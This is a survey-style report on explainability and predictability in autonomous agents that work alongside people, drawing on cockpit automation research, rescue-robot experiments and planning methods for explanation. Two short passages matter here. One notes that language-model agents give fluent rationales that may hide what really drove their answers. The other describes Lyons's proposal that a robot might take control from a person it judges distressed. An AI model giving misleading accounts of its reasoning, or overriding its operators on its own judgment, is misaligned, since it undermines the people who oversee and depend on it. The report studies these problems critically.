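# Explainability and predictability in autonomous agents that work as human teammates

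## What people need from an autonomous teammate

Human-agent teaming is the study and design of teams in which people and autonomous agents work towards a shared goal. An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses actions towards a goal for some time without step-by-step instruction. Examples include robots that search damaged buildings, self-driving vehicles, decision aids that recommend routes to a convoy, and software assistants built on language models. People who work with an agent need to know why it acts as it does and what it will do next. An agent's explainability is its ability to give reasons for its goals and actions that its teammates can understand. Its predictability is how well teammates can anticipate its actions. Much of the research on both comes from aviation, the armed forces and emergency response, where misjudging a machine can kill people.

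### From tool to teammate

On 13 May 2025, the fire brigade of Limburg-Noord, in the Netherlands, first used its exploration and extinguishing robot at a fire. The robot sprayed a burning shop from outside, then entered parts of the building where hazardous substances made the work too dangerous for people. Firefighters steered it by remote control. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) starts from this case and reports that the brigade wants to move beyond remote control, which is harder in poor visibility and adds to firefighters' already heavy workload. A more autonomous robot would take over part of that work, and its role would shift from tool to teammate.

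A teammate is a person or agent whose work depends on that of others pursuing the same goal. Teammates are interdependent when one's work requires or benefits from another's. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues made interdependence central to designing machines that function less like tools. Some interdependence is unavoidable, as when a firefighter needs a robot in a toxic room that the firefighter cannot enter. Some is optional, as when a firefighter could map a corridor alone but finishes sooner with the robot's sensor readings.

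An agent must have choices to make to count as a teammate. Being depended on is not enough, since firefighters also depend on their hoses. The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) distinguishes automated systems, which follow prescriptive rules without deviation, from autonomous ones, which compose and select among courses of action based on their knowledge of the world, themselves and the situation. The Board adds that no machine or person is strictly autonomous, so the difference is one of degree.

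This freedom of choice also hides the agent's reasons. Someone who steers a robot knows why it turned left because they chose its goal and its next move. When the robot picks its own route, it uses sensor data, stored knowledge and a ranking of options, and the person may have seen none of these. People can often work out a human colleague's thinking by consulting their own, but Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) point out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that this habit serves people badly with machines. They also note that, ironically, the more designers make an agent adapt to its user, the less predictable it may become, and the less willing the user may be to adapt in return.

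A hypothetical search robot works with a rescue leader in a damaged building. Every two minutes it proposes the next room to search, and 80% of its proposals are right. The leader, who also directs four people, receives thirty proposals an hour and cannot tell from the room numbers alone which six or so are wrong. Checking every proposal would mean doing the robot's job as well as the leader's own, while checking none would send the search the wrong way about six times an hour.

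### Automation that surprised its operators

Systematic work on this problem began with airline cockpits. Airliners of the 1980s and 1990s carried computers that could fly most of a route, and pilots repeatedly asked what the computers were doing, why they had done something, and what they would do next. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) used simulator studies, surveys and incident reports to describe what happens when pilots face these questions.

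Woods and Sarter describe automation surprises as starting with a small mismatch. The pilot enters something wrong, or the system changes its own mode based on an input, its internal logic and its sensor readings. The crew then expects the aircraft to do one thing while the computer is set to do another. Crews usually discover this from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour rather than from their displays, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover. A few of these episodes contributed to accidents, but most ended harmlessly, which Woods and Sarter credit largely to the crews' expertise at working around clumsy systems.

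They conclude that the risk is greatest when three conditions hold together: the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their knowledge of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Designers of autonomous teammates cannot remove the first condition, because acting without instructions is what makes an agent autonomous. They can only improve people's knowledge of the agent and the feedback it gives.

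Woods also co-wrote "Ten Challenges" with Klein and three others, which moved the discussion from faulty displays to the demands of teamwork. Klein and colleagues began with how people work together. In their account, joint activity requires an agreement to work together, the ability to predict and direct one another, and shared knowledge and assumptions. Prediction matters because people plan around what they expect others to do. In the invented search, the leader needs some idea of whether the robot will be in the east stairwell before confidently sending two people there. Klein and colleagues therefore asked that agents make their targets, capacities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to their teammates. They added that messages take up attention, and they doubted that any automation foreseeable at the time could fully enter into the kind of agreement people make with each other.

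Their challenges were a research programme, which they supported with cases, and military sponsors took up much the same concerns. In 2016 the Defense Science Board identified six barriers to human trust in autonomous systems. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, single out two of them. One is low observability, predictability, directability and auditability, which the Board counted as a single barrier, and the other is low mutual understanding of common goals. The Board held that testing a system before release is not enough, because performance varies in use, and that people must be able to tell while the system is running whether it is still within the limits of its competence.

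### What the person has to know and decide

To use an agent well, people need both lasting knowledge and knowledge that changes by the minute. The standard term for the second kind is situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the invented search, the leader sees that the robot has stopped on the second floor (perception), realises that rubble blocks its way (comprehension), and expects it to turn back towards the stairs within a minute (projection). Each level can fail by itself. For example, the leader may see that the robot has stopped but not know why.

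A mental model, by contrast, is a person's lasting beliefs about how an agent works and what it can do. To judge the robot's report that a room is empty, the leader needs to know both that the robot detects voices poorly through concrete (mental model) and that it is now standing behind a concrete wall (situation awareness). The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a committee's review of the field for the United States military, also distinguishes fairly stable mental models from situation models that need constant updating. It adds that when people and agents hand tasks back and forth, roles once settled in training change during the work, and everyone must keep track of them.

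People use what they know about an agent to decide how much to depend on it. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's advice or actions, whether that is to accept, check, reject or take over. Trust and reliance often differ. A leader with no time to check may accept a proposal from a robot they distrust, and a leader who trusts the robot may still check a room because a life is at stake. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it is not. Knowing that the invented robot is right in 80 of 100 proposals helps the leader calibrate trust but is not enough, because an average doesn't show where the errors occur.

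All of this adds to workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the work occupies. If workload rises too far, the person reaches overload, where more information arrives than they can process in the time available and they miss relevant items. Overload often comes from low-level information, meaning raw data, internal states and single processing steps rather than goals, reasons and consequences. Woods and Sarter describe a problem that any talkative agent can cause. People need to communicate more, both with the machine and with each other, when trouble grows and events speed up, so dealing with a clumsy machine takes the most effort when its users can least spare it.

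### Seeing through and seeing into

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses, which Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call seeing-through and seeing-into. In remote control and computer networking, transparency means seeing-through, where a technology is so well made that its users forget it and feel in direct contact with the task. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use it to mean seeing-into, where the operator should be able to see the automation's goals, activities, inner workings and effects.

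Both ideals are useful in some situations. A firefighter steering the Limburg-Noord robot by camera would like to do so without noticing the controls. Skraaning and colleagues also grant that fail-safe automation running invisibly in the background can free an operator's capacity for other work. But hidden automation becomes a problem when it fails, and they interpret the Boeing 737 MAX 8 accidents as an example. The aircraft had an automatic flight-control function called MCAS, and they cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers had deliberately kept it invisible. The accidents had several causes, and MCAS was a control function with a narrow task, far from a teammate. Still, the case shows that a competent engineer can take "transparent" to mean invisible, so it is unsafe to specify only that a system be transparent.

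Skraaning and colleagues would rename the seeing-into sense "apparency", a word that Sheridan and Verplank coined in 1978. That would have avoided some confusion, but the National Academies and Verhagen both kept "transparency". This report uses "transparency" in the seeing-into sense from here on.

### The dispute over definitions

Even within that sense, researchers disagree about how explanation relates to transparency. Endsley, Bolte and Jones (2003) gave a single broad definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022) adopts this definition but divides transparency by time. Display transparency gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, while explainability provides information "in a backward-looking manner" on the logic behind actions or recommendations.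 The committee makes this division partly because it believes that people under time pressure will base their decisions on displays and benefit from explanations mainly later. In a footnote, it allows an exception for explanations that anticipate a question and so arrive with a decision or before it.

Verhagen distinguishes transparency from explainability by what an agent communicates, not when. On his account, an agent is transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies that information by giving causes and connections. He gives the example of a robot searching for victims. If the robot proposes to search the kitchen, it discloses a plan. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there, it clarifies the plan. Announcing a next action therefore counts as transparency, and also as explainability if the agent gives its reasons.

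In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons takes a broader view than either. He includes whatever a robot and the system around it need to present to users before, during or after an interaction, and signs that the system is aware of the people it works with.

Verhagen's scheme and the committee's classify many messages the same way. Both count a proposal given with its reasons as an explanation, though the committee does so in a footnote. They differ over cases such as a log, read after the mission, that lists every room the hypothetical robot entered and when. Verhagen would call the log transparency because it contains no reasons. It fits neither of the committee's two components, since it comes too late for a real-time display and gives no rationale. The committee's two components also overlap, because it counts a system's reasons among the things that make the system transparent.

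This report borrows from both usages. Transparency is how far people can see what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next, which keeps the broad sense of 2003. Explainability concerns reasons, as in Verhagen's scheme, and an agent may give them at any time. This leaves timing as a question for experiments, whereas the committee's definition partly settles it in advance. The one departure from Verhagen is that a reason counts here only if teammates can follow it. He treats explainability as a property of the system alone and uses a separate term, understandability, for the effect on the user. Predictability also depends partly on people. The same robot may be predictable to the technician who built it and baffling to the leader. Legibility, a related but narrower term, is how quickly an observer can infer an agent's goal from the actions seen so far.

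### Reasons without predictability, and the reverse

Under these definitions, an agent can be predictable without explaining itself. Suppose the invented robot always proposed the nearest unsearched room on its left. After ten minutes, the leader could predict its next five proposals without having heard a single reason. Klein and colleagues observe that people readily hand tasks to simple deterministic mechanisms whose workings are plain, and such mechanisms need not explain themselves. But the leader could not tell whether the robot's rule suited the building, and the robot might waste an hour on the wrong wing.

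Now suppose instead that the robot gives a sound reason for every proposal, such as a voice behind one door or a heat source behind another. The leader can judge each proposal on its merits. But new readings arrive every two minutes, and the leader can't see them beforehand, so the leader still can't predict the next room or place four people ahead of time.

An experiment that Chen and colleagues describe partly supports this. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The researchers varied the robot's display using a three-level model of transparency. One version showed the robot's current state and goal, a second added the main reason for its actions, a third added its predicted outcomes, and a fourth added its uncertainty. Participants predicted the robot's future state better with the third version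 than with the first two. This result is less striking than it sounds, because a display that states the robot's expected arrival time partly answers a question about the future. Seeing the predictions also helped participants understand the robot's reasoning, so the effects of reasons and predictions were not fully separate.

That overlap makes sense because a reason helps with prediction when it reveals a rule the listener can apply next time and the listener can see the facts the rule depends on. "I go first where I detect voices" would make the invented robot more predictable to a leader who has the same audio feed. For a leader without the feed, it would explain the robot's choices but not help predict them.

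### Agents that work for hours

Until recently, most of the machines in this literature had a limited repertoire. With enough training, a pilot could learn an autopilot's modes. Language-model agents, which pursue a goal by writing text and operating other software, have no fixed set of modes to learn. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that teammates face three kinds of uncertainty about such an agent. First, it sets subgoals, calls tools and replans as it works, so nobody can tell at the start what course it will take. Second, it produces fluent rationales that can sound coherent even when they are poorly grounded in evidence. Third, the "same" agent may behave differently next week because its developer has updated the model, changed its instructions or given it a memory. These correspond closely to problems of predictability, explainability and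 the mental model. The paper is a theoretical commentary and reports no measurements of its own, but the mechanisms it describes are ordinary features of such software.

Fluent explanations deserve particular suspicion. The old cockpit computers gave no explanation, and their users knew one was missing. A language model can supply one on request, but Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that it may raise acceptance without identifying the true basis of a recommendation. Even the step-by-step reasoning that these models write before answering can omit factors that influenced the answer. The paper's stated aim for trust is appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation works against that aim.

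Misunderstandings are harder to catch early when the work is long. In the invented search, the robot reports to the leader every two minutes, and the leader can refuse a room before anyone walks there. Someone who gives a software agent an afternoon's work may see only the request and the result, with hundreds of actions in between. Mirsky and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that organises a busy week through its user's calendar and email. It may be fine for the assistant to move a routine appointment without asking, but not to cancel an important meeting, and constant requests for confirmation would make it useless. The user may discover a misunderstanding when a client writes to ask why a meeting was cancelled, much as the pilots in Woods and Sarter's studies discovered one when the aircraft flew past its intended altitude.

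## Working out what each teammate must know

An agent's messages help people only if they are relevant to decisions those people face, so a designer has to study the decisions before writing the messages. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, write as practitioners that many projects don't study users and their work, or do so hastily after users have failed to accept the design. They also warn that asking people where they would like help from a robot has limited value unless those people understand what the robot can do.

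Several methods exist for studying the decisions. They have a natural order, because interdependence analysis starts from a task analysis, and a transparency model requires a list of information to sort.

### From goals to decisions to information

Goal-directed task analysis is part of the design process that Endsley, Bolte and Jones published in 2003. The designer interviews experienced people about their goals and breaks each goal into subgoals. The designer then lists the decisions a person has to make for each subgoal and the information each decision requires at all three levels of situation awareness. Starting from goals rather than existing screens can reveal needs that no current display meets.

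One goal of the hypothetical rescue leader is to find everyone in the building alive. A subgoal is to start with the rooms most likely to have people in them, and one decision under it is whether to accept the room the robot has just proposed. To decide, the leader needs to know where the robot is and which rooms people have already searched (perception), whether the voice the robot picked up could have come from next door (comprehension), and whether the corridor will still be passable when the robot arrives (projection). The leader doesn't need to know the temperature of the robot's motors, because none of the leader's decisions depends on it. Battery charge matters only for its effects, for example on whether the robot can finish the floor before turning back. The analysis therefore filters out much low-level information before anyone designs a display.

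Endsley also divides what people must be aware of into the task, the agent and the teamwork. During the search, rescuers need to know about the fire and the casualties (the task), the condition of the robot's sensors (the agent) and who is free to carry a stretcher (the teamwork). This division is useful for checking that the interviews cover all three. Experienced rescuers can talk at length about buildings and colleagues, but most have never worked with an autonomous robot and may have little to say about one.

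Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, lists questions that people need to be able to answer about an autonomous system. They cover what information the system has and lacks about the situation, what it is doing and why, and what it will or can do in the near future. People also need to know whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions or whether they have to intervene. She adds that training people once is not enough, because developers keep updating learning systems.

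Interviews are even harder when the agent doesn't exist yet. Holder and colleagues note that designers then have no users to observe, so they must study the closest existing system and judge which needs will carry over. They can easily misjudge this. For example, a firefighter who steers a robot by camera needs a clear picture all the time, but one whose robot picks its own route may need the picture only when the robot gets stuck.

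The analysis is also one-sided, because it treats the robot as a source of information for the leader's decisions and leaves out whether the leader could help the robot and what the robot needs to know about the leader. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, used the method to work out what people needed to know about a rescue robot, then turned the results into test questions for an experiment. This shows that the method is usable, but the experiment could not show that it finds the right needs, because the test also left out any need the analysis had missed.

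### Who can do the job and who can help

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from a task analysis but argues that people and robots depend on each other in more ways than the task alone dictates. It proposes an interdependence analysis in the form of a table. Each row lists a subtask and the capacities it requires, including skills, senses and physical abilities as well as information. The columns show alternative ways to share the subtask, with one party performing it and others supporting.

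The designer then assesses everyone. A performer may be able to do the subtask reliably, do it with occasional errors, do only part of it, or not do it at all. A supporter's help may be essential, may make the work more reliable or more efficient, or may be impossible. Wherever help is possible, the designer can choose to support it, and that choice creates requirements of three kinds:

- **Observability:** each party can see what matters about the other's status and about its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings.
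- **Predictability:** each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Fong's earlier work on a robot that could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person could often tell from a picture. For the person to help, they have to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask reliably before driving on, and the answer has to change what the robot does. Fong met these requirements with a handheld screen that showed an image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

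The invented robot is right in 80 of 100 proposals, so it is also a performer that makes errors, and a leader who hears from four searchers can make its choices more reliable. The leader needs to see the evidence for a proposal, know how long there is to object before the robot sets off, and have a way to refuse. Goal-directed task analysis would probably have identified the need for evidence, but it doesn't cover the way to refuse, because that is a control rather than a piece of information.

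Knowing a robot's next action is much more useful to its teammates if they can still change it. Johnson and colleagues' entry in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge illustrates this. In the challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, and one task involved picking up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but this kept failing because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. They then played the script one step at a time and showed each action in advance, but a failure still meant aborting and writing a new script. The final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. Over the five hose runs of the competition, 8 of 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

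The team placed first of 26, scoring 52 of 60 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for Johnson and colleagues' method, though they present it as support. They built the entry themselves, the teams differed in many other ways, and the paper includes no comparison with a version designed without the table. Johnson and colleagues also acknowledge that a creative designer could have developed the same features without the table.

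The table has practical limits too. It grows with every subtask and every way of sharing that subtask, and the invented search already involves a robot, a leader and four other people. It also doesn't measure how much information a busy leader can take in. Johnson and colleagues say that designers should aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

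### Sorting the needs into what, why and what next

By this stage the designer has a long list of needs and no order in it. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014 and revised in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, sorts what an agent discloses into three levels:

- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
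- **Level 2:** its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
- **Level 3:** the outcomes it projects, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

The levels correspond to Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they are independent of one another, so an agent can disclose a forecast without giving its reasons. For a single proposal, the invented robot might report "heading for room 14 to look for people" at level 1, "I detected a voice near its door, and the east stairs are blocked" at level 2, and "I will arrive in 90 seconds, but the voice may be coming from room 15" at level 3.

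Sorting a list in this way exposes gaps. If it has ten items at level 1 and none at level 3, the leader will have to work out without help what happens next. A gap at level 2 can prevent an operator from correcting the agent's reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that plans around three constraints. Its operator has intelligence, unavailable to the agent, that one of them is unimportant. The operator can tell the agent to ignore that constraint only if the agent has disclosed it.

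Designers can use the model to sort information into levels, but not to choose which information to display. Motor temperature, for example, is part of the robot's current state, so it fits level 1 as well as the robot's position does. The earlier analysis of decisions rules out motor temperature. A designer who skips that analysis and fills in the three levels may end up with a crowded display.

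Researchers have tested the model in experiments that show whether adding a level to a particular display helps with a particular task, but these experiments can't establish that the three levels cover everything people need. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that compared amounts of transparency and concluded that the findings were not clear-cut about how much transparency to provide, or what type. All five studies shared authors with the 2018 revision of the model, so the evidence was not independent of the model's developers.

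Chen and colleagues noted that their 2014 model covered only what an agent communicates about itself. Their revised model adds roles and responsibilities within the team, and has the person share goals, reasoning and projections with the agent too. It also links the levels, so if the invented robot changes its route, its reasons and forecast change as well. A display that updated the destination but kept the old arrival time would mislead the leader.

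When the revision appeared, experiments had not yet tested the two-way part. Holder and colleagues later observed that far fewer studies had examined the flow of information from people to agents than from agents to people. They do, however, describe how the idea was used to design an AI that acts as a junior cyber analyst. Its designers first mapped the information the AI would need and produce at each level, along with the uncertainties, and then worked out how the person working with it would need to interact with that information.

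### What the agent understands about people

Lyons had already argued in 2013 that a robot should communicate its understanding of the people it works with. As Bhaskara summarises his scheme, "robot-to-human" transparency covers the robot's purpose, its task, how it reaches decisions and how it senses its surroundings. Much of this overlaps with the three levels, but purpose goes further, since people should also know, for instance, whether the robot might override their orders and why. "Robot-of-human" transparency covers the robot's understanding of who is responsible for which task and of a person's cognitive, emotional and physical state.

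This second kind matters because an agent acts on its information about the people around it, which may be wrong. Suppose the invented robot's records have two firefighters searching the east wing when they have gone outside for fresh air tanks. The robot will keep proposing rooms elsewhere. Each proposal may look reasonable, and the leader cannot find the mistake unless the robot shows where its records place the two firefighters. The supply-carrying robot in the experiment that Chen and colleagues describe had a display item that showed its understanding of what its squad teammates were doing.

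Estimates of a person's state are harder to justify. In Lyons's scheme, a robot that detects fatigue or distress could raise an alert, then recommend more autonomy for itself or take control if the person's condition makes the situation unsafe. If the robot mistook a leader's fast pulse for distress and took control, it would cause a new automation surprise during a rescue. It could show its estimate first and let the leader dispute it, but that would distract the leader at a bad moment. The studies in Bhaskara's review compared disclosures about the agent's plans, reasons and forecasts, so they did not test this part of the scheme.

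### The invented search, worked through

The table below combines these methods for three joint tasks in the invented search.

| Joint task | Who does it, who can help | Leader must see | Leader must predict | Leader must be able to | Robot must know about people, and show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next room | Robot proposes. Leader can correct it | Robot's position, rooms searched, evidence for the proposal | When it sets off and arrives, and how sure it is of the room | Refuse, or name another room | Which rooms people have searched or are heading for |
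| Search a room full of gas | Robot only. People cannot enter | How much of the room it has covered, and what it cannot detect there | When it will finish or have to leave | Send it back over an area, or call it out | Who is waiting outside for the result |
| Bring out a casualty | People carry. Robot finds a clear route | Casualty's location, blocked passages | Where the robot will be when the carriers arrive, and which way it will lead them | Stop it, or change the route | Where the carriers are and how fast they can move |

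Each method produced something that the others probably would not have. The list omits motor data and raw scans because the goal analysis found no decision that uses them. The interdependence analysis supplied the controls and the distinction between optional help (choosing a room) and essential help (carrying a casualty). Checking the list against level 3 of the transparency model added the robot's degree of certainty about the room. The last column follows from Lyons's argument.

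The most important information also differs from row to row. The leader can attend to other things while the robot is alone in the gas, and mainly needs to know afterwards what the robot might have missed. During the carry, teammates need to predict the robot's next turn, because a wrong guess could send people with a stretcher into a dead end.

### Closer work, different needs

Verhagen argues in his thesis that an agent's autonomy and its interdependence with people determine what those people need to know about it. In a 2022 experiment, Verhagen and colleagues tested the claim about interdependence. Each of 72 online participants worked with a virtual robot, RescueBot, to find eight victims in a simulated disaster area and deliver them in a set order within ten minutes.

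Every participant did the task twice. In the low-interdependence version, the participant and the robot each had four victims and a separate place to deliver them. In the high-interdependence version, they shared all eight victims and one delivery point. RescueBot also needed help in this version, because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls.

Each of four groups of 18 participants worked with a robot that communicated differently. The silent robot spoke only to ask for help. The transparent robot announced its actions, findings and decisions, for example that it was moving to a certain area. The explainable robot added a reason each time, such as that the area was the closest one not yet searched. The adaptive robot gave each kind of reason only once, and it left out less important messages in the last five minutes.

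To measure situation awareness, the researchers paused each task twice and asked eight questions about the robot. They measured workload with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The table gives the mean scores, with situation awareness as the percentage of correct answers.

| Robot | Awareness, low interdependence | Awareness, high interdependence | Workload, low interdependence | Workload, high interdependence |
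|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18 | 56 | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42 | 59 | 35 | 39 |
| Adaptive | 44 | 69 | 34 | 37 |
| Explainable | 47 | 71 | 30 | 37 |

When the work was separate, participants with any of the three robots that communicated had significantly better awareness than those with the silent robot, who scored about as well as guessing would, given that most questions had five possible answers. Adding reasons to the announcements improved awareness little. When the work was shared, only the explainable robot's group scored significantly higher than the silent robot's group. Workload averaged 39.4 in shared work and 34.5 in separate work, but the researchers found no evidence that announcements or reasons increased it.

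People may need announcements for separate work and reasons for shared work, but the evidence is uncertain because three of the eight test questions differed between the two versions. In the shared task, participants had to say which victims RescueBot could not carry and which it could not identify. The silent robot's requests for help gave clues to both answers, which may account for part of its group's jump from 18% to 56%. The explainable robot stated both answers when it explained that it needed help because it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults and could not distinguish the children. These two questions made up a quarter of the score, and the gap between the explainable and silent groups was only 15 points. The shared task also dropped the only question about what the robot would do next, so it did not test whether reasons help people predict the robot's actions when the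 work is closely coupled.

The changed questions still support the claim that information needs change with interdependence, because the robot's limits became worth asking about once its teammate had to make up for them. But the researchers derived the questions from a goal-directed task analysis, not from participants' behaviour.

Team performance did not differ significantly between the four kinds of robot. Across participants, however, each extra percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance in the shared task and 0.10 more in the separate one. This correlation can't show that awareness caused the better performance. Participants with the silent and transparent robots did a larger share of the rescuing in the shared task than in the separate one, while those who received reasons showed no significant increase. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that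 reasons may help people divide the work.

The shared version of the experiment removed the division of labour, gave the robot new weaknesses, and was probably harder, so the differences can't be attributed to any one of these changes. The participants came from university mailing lists and personal contacts, and the robot moved around a flat grid on a screen. *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, by Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues, describes a later experiment with 80 people on how interdependence affects trust. Verhagen's thesis presents the results as first evidence that joint action helps people calibrate their trust.

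This means a designer has to redo the analysis whenever the division of work changes, including in the middle of a mission. Suppose the microphone on the robot in the example fails, and one of the four searchers has to listen at each door instead. Help with choosing a room, which used to be optional, is now essential. The leader needs to know the robot's next stop early enough to get someone there, and the robot needs to know when that person has arrived.

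## Giving reasons for goals and actions

The reason an agent gives for an action may not help the person who hears it, or may not be what made the agent act.

Early AI programs mostly failed in the first way. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, reasoned by chaining rules together and explained a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) acknowledges that such lists improved people's trust in the program and their insight into it, but agrees with the computer scientist Tim Miller that they rest on a narrow view of what people want from an explanation. At the extreme, the program recites all its reasoning without taking account of the listener. Agents built on language models, though fluent, are more prone to the second failure.

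### Reading a reason off a plan

The easiest agent to explain is one whose goals a designer has written down. Many such agents follow a belief-desire-intention design. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the states it would like to bring about, and intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. The designer arranges the goals in a hierarchy, with broad goals at the top, subgoals below them and single actions at the bottom. Each action has conditions, which are beliefs the agent must hold before taking it.

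Suppose the invented rescue robot is on its way to room 14 and pushes open a fire door. Its program records the action, the goal directly above it, the belief that triggered it and the action due next. Each of the last three entries supplies a reason:

- **The goal:** "I want to get to room 14."
- **The triggering belief:** "The fire door is closed."
- **The step it enables:** "Then I can drive into the west corridor."

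A simple template can turn the entries into sentences, so the robot needs no further reasoning to explain itself. All three reasons are true, but some are more useful than others. The rescue leader can probably see on the camera that the door is closed but may not know where the robot is going, so the goal is the best reason here. However, a goal can't explain a choice between options that all serve it. When the robot proposes room 14, its goal is to find people, which would justify room 15 just as well. The better reason is its belief that a voice came from near room 14. Reasons that name the step an action enables are most useful when the action looks wrong by itself, for example when the robot drives away from a casualty because it needs a wider space to turn round.

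There is little direct evidence on which kind of reason people need. *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams* (Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Broekens and colleagues for the claim that people prefer explanations that communicate an agent's intent. That favours reasons that state goals, but people may prefer a reason without learning much from it. In an experiment for a student project at Delft, Nagy and colleagues tested whether reasons help people predict an agent. They listed candidate reasons that linked an action to a goal, compared it with an alternative, or cited a property of the action itself, then picked the best by criteria such as simplicity, generality and truth.

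The 27 participants each worked with a software agent to collect coloured blocks from rooms in a set order. The experimenters paused the task at fixed moments and asked what the agent would do next. Participants answered correctly 82% of the time when the agent reported only facts about the rooms and blocks, 89% when it reported only its own actions, 85% when it reported both, and 89% when it reported both and gave reasons. The differences were not significant.

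This result is weak evidence against giving reasons. Each group had six or seven people, and everyone was already predicting well, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The agent also explored unvisited rooms in random order until it knew where the next block was, and no truthful reason can help anyone predict a random choice. The experiment couldn't rank the three types either, because the last group received a mixture of all of them.

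Stating goals seems to change how people feel about a partnership. In the user study in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), an agent told its human teammates the goals it had inferred. They perceived the collaboration as better, and some acted more strategically, for example by saving the agent steps, but their task performance did not reliably improve.

### Why this and not that

A leader who asks "why room 14?" usually has some other room in mind. Researchers who study explanation call the agent's action the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". A contrastive reason explains why the agent chose the fact over the foil, so the right answer depends on the foil. If the leader of the invented search expected room 15, the robot should mention the voice it detected near room 14. If the leader expected the robot to come back and recharge, it should instead say that its battery will last another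 forty minutes.

Miller drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that people expect explanations to be contrastive (explaining why one action was chosen over another) and selective. Any action has a long causal history. A robot may be heading for room 14 because it heard a voice, but also because its motors have power, the corridor is wide enough and someone called the fire brigade. People cite only one or two of these causes. They choose them largely by comparing the action with the alternative, or foil, since a cause common to both, such as working motors, can't explain why the robot preferred one of them.

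Experts who worked with an agent on morally difficult decisions behaved much as this account would predict. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* reports that they most often requested an explanation when the agent's choice conflicted with their own initial decision, which served as the foil. But they requested explanations only occasionally, mainly because they felt short of time. In one arrangement, where the agent's decision speed overwhelmed all of them, they felt they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

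If the person does ask, a planner can compute the answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats the question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. Suppose the robot is taking the west corridor to room 14 and the leader asks why it isn't using the east one. The planner requires the route to use the east corridor, plans again and compares the two plans. The robot can then reply that the east corridor would take six minutes and the west takes five. The robot doesn't need to know what the leader believes, because the leader's question names the alternative to compare.

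An agent that can't observe everything relevant to its plan chooses a policy (a rule for what to do after each possible observation) instead of a fixed route, so explaining its choice requires a more elaborate comparison. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) generate contrastive reasons for such agents from counterfactual paths, the courses an agent could have followed but did not.

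### The smallest correction

A busy leader may never ask for an explanation, so the robot has to estimate what the leader believes and work out from that what would puzzle them. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) built a formal method on this idea in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They argue that a plan needs explaining when it is the best one in the agent's model of the task but not in the person's, and that the explanation should correct the person's model.

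A model here contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, each with its cost, its preconditions and its effects. Call the robot's model R and the person's model H. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and Cmin(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. A plan that can't work in a model has infinite cost there. The robot has chosen a plan π that is optimal for it:

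C(π, R) = Cmin(R)

The person is puzzled because a cheaper plan seems to exist:

C(π, H) > Cmin(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections E that changes H into an updated model H′. Every correction must bring H closer to R, so the robot can't win agreement by telling the person something it believes to be false. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the updated model:

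C(π, H′) = Cmin(H′)

The minimally complete explanation is the one with the fewest corrections that meets this condition.

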